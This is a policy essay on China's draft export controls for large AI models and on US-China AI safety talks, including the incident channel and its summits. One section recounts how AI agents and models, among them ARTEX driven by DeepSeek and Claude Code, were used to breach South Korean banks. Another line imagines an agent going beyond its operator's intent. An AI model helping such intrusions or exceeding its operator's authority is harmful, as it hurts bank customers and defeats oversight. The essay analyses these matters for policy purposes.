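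Beijing also has a more self-interested reason for restraint. Reuters reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026, carried by AsiaOne) that Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. A government that knows of software flaws others haven't found can use them for espionage, but it loses that advantage if everyone else can download the model that found them.

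### From the July talks to the October draft

According to the same Reuters report, Chinese officials talked in July to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that the talks also discussed barring foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, and applying closer scrutiny when foreigners buy Chinese companies that develop strategic technologies, particularly AI agents.

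The October draft is much milder on the first two ideas. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models online, and Chinese companies that have chips made abroad would get simplified licences. The ministries kept the third. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (CCTV News, 2026) that officials had listened to the main companies before drafting. Presumably the companies objected to losing their foreign customers.

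The emphasis on ownership makes sense after the Manus affair, which Rong recounts. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, became famous in the spring of 2025, and the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the deal was off. The regulators had to undo a sale that Meta had already announced, whereas under the new rules a company would have to come to the government first.

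### What the draft covers

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) explains that it has two parts. Nobody may export the prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while exporters of the restricted ones must go through a review.

In the notice *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce lists 40 proposed additions to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports: 23 in AI, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The AI items concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Exports of 14 of the 40 technologies would be prohibited, and exports of the other 26 would be restricted.

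The prohibited list includes software that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). AI tools that help find software flaws are only restricted.

The notice leaves the technical thresholds to an annex. The most widely reported one is 2 trillion parameters, and it holds up. Rong gives it as 20,000 *yi*, a Chinese unit of 100 million, which makes 2 × 10^12. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) has the same number. But size is only one of three tests, and Rong explains that a model's core technology is restricted if it meets any of them:

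- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank in the world's top ten.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are over the size limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under it but ranks in the top ten. Rong expects the new rules to have no real effect on DeepSeek V4-Pro or on the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, because their weights are already public. That exemption doesn't cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. The ranking test is the least satisfactory of the three because it depends on whose ranking officials use, and because a model would drop out of the top ten once enough better ones appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

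There are separate thresholds for agents, such as a system that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, and for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. For an ordinary developer, though, the way a model leaves the country matters more than its size:

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They already have it, because the developer published it earlier | Outside the controls |
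| They use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, with automatic approval |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, with automatic approval possible |
| A foreign customer installs it in its own data centre | Licence, after an ordinary review |

The second row contrasts sharply with the American order of June 2026, which required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Fable 5.

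### Does an unpublished model count as public?

The notice exempts technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. If the exemption also covered unpublished models that their developers intended to publish, the controls would never apply to open weights. Otherwise, every future flagship model would need permission.

The spokesperson's answers settle most of this by treating past and future releases separately. Technology that is already public falls outside export management, while "open-sourcing" AI technology appears in a list of exports that qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences. Caixin also reads the draft as exempting past releases and allowing automatic approval for future ones. Publishing a previously unreleased model is therefore an export.

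For now, the difference may amount to some paperwork. The spokesperson promised that exporters in this category could "basically" ship as soon as they had filed. But Beijing could tell officials who now issue these licences automatically to review the applications first. Washington has no such step to tighten because it doesn't license the publication of weights.

The draft also repeats an oddity of the abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule and uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. Installing a very large model for one foreign bank would require a real review, but releasing it to everyone would not. The American drafters had to worry about the First Amendment, while the Chinese drafters apparently chose this because they wanted open source to continue.

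The draft's prohibition on AI-driven malicious code could also cover general models. The ministries probably had specialised attack software in mind, but a general model such as GLM-5.3 can also find flaws and build working exploits. If officials decided that such a model contained the prohibited technology, they could block its release without amending the catalogue. An automatic licence would not help, because prohibited technologies cannot be licensed. A narrow definition in the final version would remove much of this uncertainty.

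### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Part of the new system took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies before making them, including transfers already under way. They must register if they sell the technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Companies decide for themselves whether the requirement applies to them.

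Open release fits this scheme badly. A developer that publishes weights under an open licence is literally licensing them for use abroad. But the form requires the recipient, the country and the expected price, and a file on Hugging Face has no particular recipient and is free.

Moonshot provided a test within weeks, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning around 3 trillion parameters, which is well over the proposed limit. Whatever Moonshot did about registration didn't delay the release for long.

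Moonshot also made a concession to safety. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. The state newspaper China Daily also reported, in *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), that Moonshot had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The draft is very unlikely to have caused this, since Moonshot announced the model only a week after the draft came out. But the ministries had consulted leading companies beforehand, and July's poor test results for Kimi K3 were public, so Moonshot could have anticipated the draft. Outsiders can now fine-tune the weights to find out how much hacking skill is missing.

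The public comment period ended on November 15. Six days later People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published its long article in praise of open models. It opened with the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, called the model the largest open-source one in the world, and did not mention the draft. The newspaper probably wouldn't have printed this if the leadership were about to end such releases, though an article isn't a licensing decision. DeepSeek also seems to expect the releases to continue. In December it published detailed conditions for open release, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the government was going to forbid it.

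The ministries published the draft of the last catalogue revision in January 2025 and the final version on July 15. A similar pace would put the final AI list at roughly the spring of 2027. The earlier draft, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容*, had one new entry, three deletions and one amended entry. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) gives the same tally for the final version. Public comments may not change much this time either, though AI is a far more contentious subject than the battery materials and old building techniques in the last revision.

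### A safety measure or a bargaining chip?

Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry's stated aim is to prevent "improper proliferation" and loss of control. The spokesperson warned of attacks on critical infrastructure and of what "non-state actors" could do with AI that writes malicious code. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said something similar in May. The spokesperson also said that the controls targeted no particular country. On this reading, the two governments have separately developed the same worry and could discuss what to restrict.

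The prohibited items fit the reading that Beijing mainly fears criminals quite well, but the rest of the draft doesn't. A government with that fear would be strictest about publication, the only way criminals can get the weights anonymously, yet the ministries made it one of the easiest routes. The registration form mainly covers the parties, the technology, its use and its price, and there is no sign that companies must submit safety tests. The spokesperson also promised extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, though members are no less likely than non-members to have hackers.

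The other reading is that Beijing is turning its models into something it can withhold. Rong writes that the control list gives China bargaining chips and a bottom line in international talks on AI governance. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't shutting off the supply now "but is making clear that it can". Some Chinese researchers would go much further. South China Morning Post's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) describes a research team's proposed list of 63 sectors in which China could restrict exports, though the proposal was not government policy.

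China has bargained with export controls before. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and some other materials to the United States. In November 2025, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce, it suspended the ban until November 27, 2026, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Nov. 10)* (2025). In August 2026 it tightened controls on drone parts for the United States and placed seven American companies on a retaliation list. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that American actions had left it no choice.

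The October draft looks different from both. It names no country and isn't a response to any American measure, and the ministries asked for comments first. Beijing could still use it to bargain later, because a general control, once in place, is easy to apply to one country.

But open weights would make a poor bargaining chip against the United States. If Beijing stopped releases, Airbnb would still have its copy of Qwen, and the Republican chairmen behind the House report would welcome losing access to the next version. A developer also can't publish a model for everyone except Americans, so withholding one would hurt Singapore and Brazil, which China is trying to win over, at least as much. Private deployments and company sales are better suited to applying pressure, because officials can approve them for one country and refuse them for another. The draft also gives officials the most control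 over these transfers.

Protecting an industrial lead is a simpler motive than either, and it probably explains more of the draft. CSET saw the battery technologies added in 2025 as a sign of China's confidence that it led the world in them. The solar items in the new draft fit that pattern, and so does restricting a model because it ranks in the global top ten.

How officials apply the rules will be better evidence of their purpose than the text. If they care mainly about safety, they should ask for test results before approving a release, and should worry more about a small model that can build exploits than a huge one that writes good financial reports. They should also keep a dangerous model off Chinese download sites, since criminals in China are as much of a threat as criminals abroad. And they shouldn't lift a safety restriction because Washington has lowered a tariff.

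If Beijing were using approvals to bargain with Washington, the pattern would be different. It would start refusing them after American sanctions, for example if the Commerce Department put Moonshot on the Entity List, and stop when the sanctions were lifted. American buyers would also wait longer for licences than Malaysian buyers, who would get theirs in a week.

A refusal to let Z.ai publish a model as strong as Mythos 5 during a trade dispute would be the hardest case to interpret, because either motive would explain it. American officials could learn something by asking what the Chinese testers had found, since a ministry that had stopped the release for safety reasons would have test results and some interest in sharing them.

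## Have the safety talks been kept apart from the dispute over models?

In 2026, the United States and China exchanged restrictions and accusations over AI, but these didn't visibly stop them from talking about AI safety. Neither government has had to give up much for the talks so far, though, and the officials who lead them also negotiate over trade, so the separation between the talks and the dispute hasn't yet been seriously tested.

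The three views of Chinese open-weight models lead to different predictions about the talks. If the spread of models makes cooperation easier, the talks should go ahead whatever happens with chips, and should soon turn to models that both sides can download. If the two countries now compete over the models, disputes about distillation and market share should delay or dominate the talks. If export controls give Washington leverage, Chinese concessions should follow American pressure.

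### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. He and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the talks would produce best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. Taken literally, that aim rules out open release, because anyone can download published weights. Either Bessent was thinking only of closed models such as Mythos, or the talks would eventually have to deal with open weights.

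The first talks came four months later, on September 20, when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Chinese report, Zhang's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about economic and trade consultations and covers AI in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the Geneva meeting of 2024. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

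Xi came to Washington that week. On the morning of September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology as it was and that this was "China's position also". Hours later Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

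Late the next day, the White House published a fact sheet with two results: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel on September 26 and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

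Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two sides expected to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the most useful topic for open-weight models that either government has named in public.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The result Bessent announced was that humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI would not be allowed to take major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The main American and Chinese reports of the summit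 don't mention a separate session of the SI Dialogue or any exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met its deadline.

### Two vocabularies

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, and said in its fact sheet that the two countries had agreed to do the same. Beijing doesn't seem to feel bound by this. In the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi talks about "artificial intelligence" and Trump about "super intelligence".

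This may be harmless, but the incident channel is for "SI incidents", and an official who took the term in the researchers' sense could decide that a break-in that used a small, cheap model didn't qualify.

The accounts of Shenzhen also differ in substance. In the Chinese account, Xi calls for both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but there is no mention of military decisions. Xi's wording is broad enough to cover the pledge Bessent described, but it commits China to less. Perhaps Xi accepted the pledge in private and preferred not to publicize it.

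None of these accounts mentions open-weight models or distillation as part of an agreement. This omission is weak evidence of what the officials discussed, because the published summaries contain at most a few sentences on AI, and governments leave out delicate topics as well as ones that never came up. Both sides may consider open release a matter for each country to decide, or they may have tried to discuss it and failed to agree. Still, neither government has publicly promised the other anything about open weights.

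### Did the disputes delay the talks?

The table covers steps that concern AI or other technology and leaves out wider disputes, such as the one over American sanctions on Chinese refineries. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists those sanctions among the hostile acts just before the May visit.

| Date in 2026 | Cooperative step | Coercive step |
|---|---|---|
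| April 23 | | A White House memo accuses mostly Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation |
| May 13–15 | Beijing summit: the leaders agree to hold a government dialogue on AI | |
| June 12 | | The United States requires a licence for foreigners to use two Anthropic models, until June 30 |
| Late July | | US officials accuse Moonshot of distillation, and Bessent threatens sanctions |
| August | | China tightens controls on drone parts for the United States and lists seven American companies for retaliation |
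| September 8 | | US security agencies accuse six Chinese developers of distillation |
| September 20 | New York talks: the governments hold their first AI dialogue since Trump returned to office | |
| September 24–25 | Washington summit: SI Dialogue and incident channel | |
| October 16 | | China proposes export controls on its largest AI models, without naming a target country |
| November 16 | | The United States announces new limits on chips and rented computing power |
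| November 19 | Shenzhen summit: humans to be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | |
| November 20 | | Two House committee chairmen urge limits on the use of Chinese models |

Three of the American steps came shortly before a meeting: the April memo three weeks before, the September advisory 12 days before and the November chip rule three days before. Each meeting went ahead. The November case is the best evidence that the two governments can keep the issues separate, because the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, the kind of timing Xiao had asked both governments to avoid. But Xi had his own reason to avoid a public row with Trump, his most important guest, because he was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen that week.

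In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control, publicly citing American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason. It did not do the same with the AI talks in 2026.

If the dispute over models delayed the safety talks, it most likely did so over the summer. The June order and the accusations against Moonshot both came between the May agreement and the first talks in September, and they may have slowed the preparations. It is equally plausible that the officials left AI until they met on trade, which they already had to do before Xi's visit.

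The influence may also have run the other way, with the wish for good relations discouraging coercion. By mid-November the administration had not imposed the sanctions that Bessent threatened in July. If diplomacy kept Moonshot off the Entity List, the issues were linked, though in a way that supporters of cooperation would probably welcome. The public record doesn't show whether it did. The administration may have lacked evidence it was willing to show, or it may have been protecting the tariff truce more than the AI talks.

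### Was safety traded for chips?

Looser chip export controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. He didn't get them, and two months later the controls became tighter. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy (AsiaOne). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug and some hand-holding but no progress on chips or export controls. Fudan University (2026) cites Greer as saying that chip controls had not been a major topic in Beijing in May either.

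A looser link is harder to rule out. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing hoped in May to prevent new tariffs and export controls by extending the truce. Agreeing to talk about AI would have helped keep relations friendly while requiring little of Beijing. If that was part of the plan, the November rule was a disappointment, though Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks three days after Commerce announced it.

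China's partners link safety to technology access more bluntly. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, warned at the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

The record offers only limited evidence that pressure produces concessions. Xi endorsed human control of AI in Shenzhen just after the new chip rule, but the rule can't have caused that position, because he had said nearly the same thing at the White House eight weeks earlier. Bessent may still be right that the American lead brought China into the talks, since that claim doesn't depend on the order of later events.

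The separation may also be partly bureaucratic. The Commerce Department writes the chip rules and the Treasury leads the talks, so the two departments can pursue different policies without anyone having decided to keep safety and chips apart. Treasury Secretary Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Lutnick over chips before playing them down in November.

The same officials, though, negotiate both AI safety and the dispute over models. Bessent leads for the United States on tariffs and AI incidents, and he also threatened sanctions over distillation. He Lifeng leads for China on trade. The Chinese commerce ministry, which announced the first AI dialogue, also denied the distillation charge and helped draft the October export controls. This arrangement helps because these officials are powerful and meet often, but a breakdown over tariffs could easily halt the AI talks too.

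The two subjects were barely separate in Bessent's interview after Shenzhen. He said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", but also that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials who heard both remarks could reasonably wonder which one described American policy on safety.

The main reason for caution is that neither government has had to give up much for any of the cooperation so far. They agreed to talk, to set up a channel and, if Bessent is right, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this required either of them to delay a model, release a chip or reveal a secret, so neither would have gained much by cancelling it. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal could still strain the relationship.

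### The South Korean bank breaches

On September 30, five days after the White House announced the incident channel, news broke that someone had hacked several South Korean financial institutions. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the hacks hit at least seven institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of them, and the exposed records included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin and Hana reported 119 and 89 affected customers. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack easily.

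CrowdStrike, an American security firm, published its analysis on October 7. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool for penetration testing, which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX relies on a language model, and the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, and asked Claude about marketplaces for stolen Korean data.

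Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the person speaks Chinese and wanted money, based on the Chinese-language prompts and the use of ARTEX. The use of ARTEX is poor evidence, because anyone could have downloaded the tool. The attacker also asked Claude to write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher from Guangdong province. The attacker had first entered a birth date that would make this person 19, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, and police found that most of the 28 internet addresses they had traced hid the attacker's tracks. The headline of AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) nevertheless placed the suspect in China.

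An incident channel should correct that kind of guess. In the first days, officials in Seoul and Washington couldn't know whether the attacker was a thief, a Chinese government operation or an agent that had gone further than its operator intended. Beijing could have used the channel to deny responsibility and offer to examine the server in Hong Kong that CrowdStrike identified as the attacker's main base. Washington would have had to decide whether to believe it, but even a doubtful denial with an offer of evidence is better than silence. A channel also helps only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

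It is less clear who would have had a formal duty to notify whom. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent has said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. On that basis, Beijing would have warned Washington about the DeepSeek model and GLM-5.3, and Washington would have warned Beijing about Grok and Claude. South Korea, which had been attacked, isn't part of the channel and would have heard from neither government.

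It was also unlikely that either government would be the first to know about the break-ins, since they happened at Korean banks and a private American company then published which models the attacker had used. A theft of customer data in a third country may not be serious enough for the channel. Berkowitz notes that the governments haven't made clear which incidents would qualify, and it is unclear from the reports of the breaches whether anyone used the channel.

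The reports don't explain how the attacker ran V4.1-Flash, and that determines what DeepSeek could have told Beijing. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, the company could search its logs, close the account and give the police whatever payment details it held. If the attacker used a downloaded copy, DeepSeek had no records and no way to stop the attack. It could still help investigators interpret the files CrowdStrike found. It could also test how readily the model attacks a bank when ARTEX directs it, and train the next version to refuse.

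The developer of ARTEX went further, announcing that the project would become closed-source and receive no more updates, as AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026) reports. But this doesn't disable the copies that people already have, and it may hurt security teams that used ARTEX for its proper purpose, since they also lose the updates.

Ordinary police cooperation may work better than the channel for much of this. According to Xiong, Xi said in Shenzhen that American and Chinese cooperation against telecom and online fraud had produced good results. Investigators who already work together on fraud could ask for a server in Hong Kong without first agreeing on what "super intelligence" means.

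Someone used Chinese and American models together against banks in a third country, which gives people who think open models make cooperation easier a good example of a shared problem. But CrowdStrike apparently needed no help from Beijing for its analysis, and Hugging Face had needed none in July.

Those who see the models as an object of rivalry took the breaches as further proof that Chinese AI is dangerous. The House chairmen cited them in November, and on the same day Bessent complained about Chinese models in cyberattacks, without naming a case. Both governments had reason to investigate the breaches together, but within two months the breaches had become part of the argument over Chinese models, much as the rivalry view would predict. Citing them against Chinese models is selective, because the attacker also used Grok and Claude Code.

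The case fits the argument for export controls less well. The attacker relied mainly on V4.1-Flash, despite also having GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time. Controls meant to delay China's strongest models would do little about cheaper ones that are good enough to attack a poorly defended bank. Supporters of the controls could reply that this is why governments need to act before a model is published. The head of South Korea's financial regulator admitted that the official response had been inadequate even in "very basic areas", and said the government might relax the rules that isolate banks' internal networks so that banks could use outside AI services for defence.

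### How to judge separation in 2027

A better test would need a coercive step that hurts the other side, taken shortly before a meeting with something at stake. Suppose the Commerce Department puts Moonshot on the Entity List two weeks before a session of the SI Dialogue that is due to compare methods for testing open-weight models. Separation has worked if the session takes place on time and the testers still compare their methods, and has failed if Beijing cancels and cites the listing. The roles could also be reversed, with Beijing refusing export licences for its models and Washington deciding whether to attend.

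Governments often postpone meetings without giving a reason, so a single unexplained delay after a new sanction would prove little. Two or three such delays in a year would be hard to explain as scheduling conflicts. A dialogue that met on schedule but only repeated that humans should control AI would count as separate from the dispute, though it would be of little use.

A friendly bargain would also fail to keep the safety talks separate from the dispute. If Washington allowed the sale of better chips in return for a Chinese promise to test models before publishing them, the tests might make everyone safer for a while, but the next quarrel over chips would put them at risk. Some people may think the benefit justifies that risk, but they should still describe the bargain as linkage.

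The incident channel would be easier to judge if the two governments published the threshold for using it and named the offices that answer. They could also rehearse with an invented case based on the Korean breaches, which would suit the exercise because the victim was a third country and the tools came from both sides. Outsiders probably won't see the messages, but a yearly count of alerts sent and answered would at least show whether the channel still worked during a dispute.

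The failure to mention open weights means very little after only one or two rounds of talks. But if the dialogue meets several times in 2027 and publishes agreed topics in some detail without including open-weight models, it will be fair to suspect that at least one side is keeping them out. An early indication may come in mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami with the tariff cuts and the future of the truce still unsettled.
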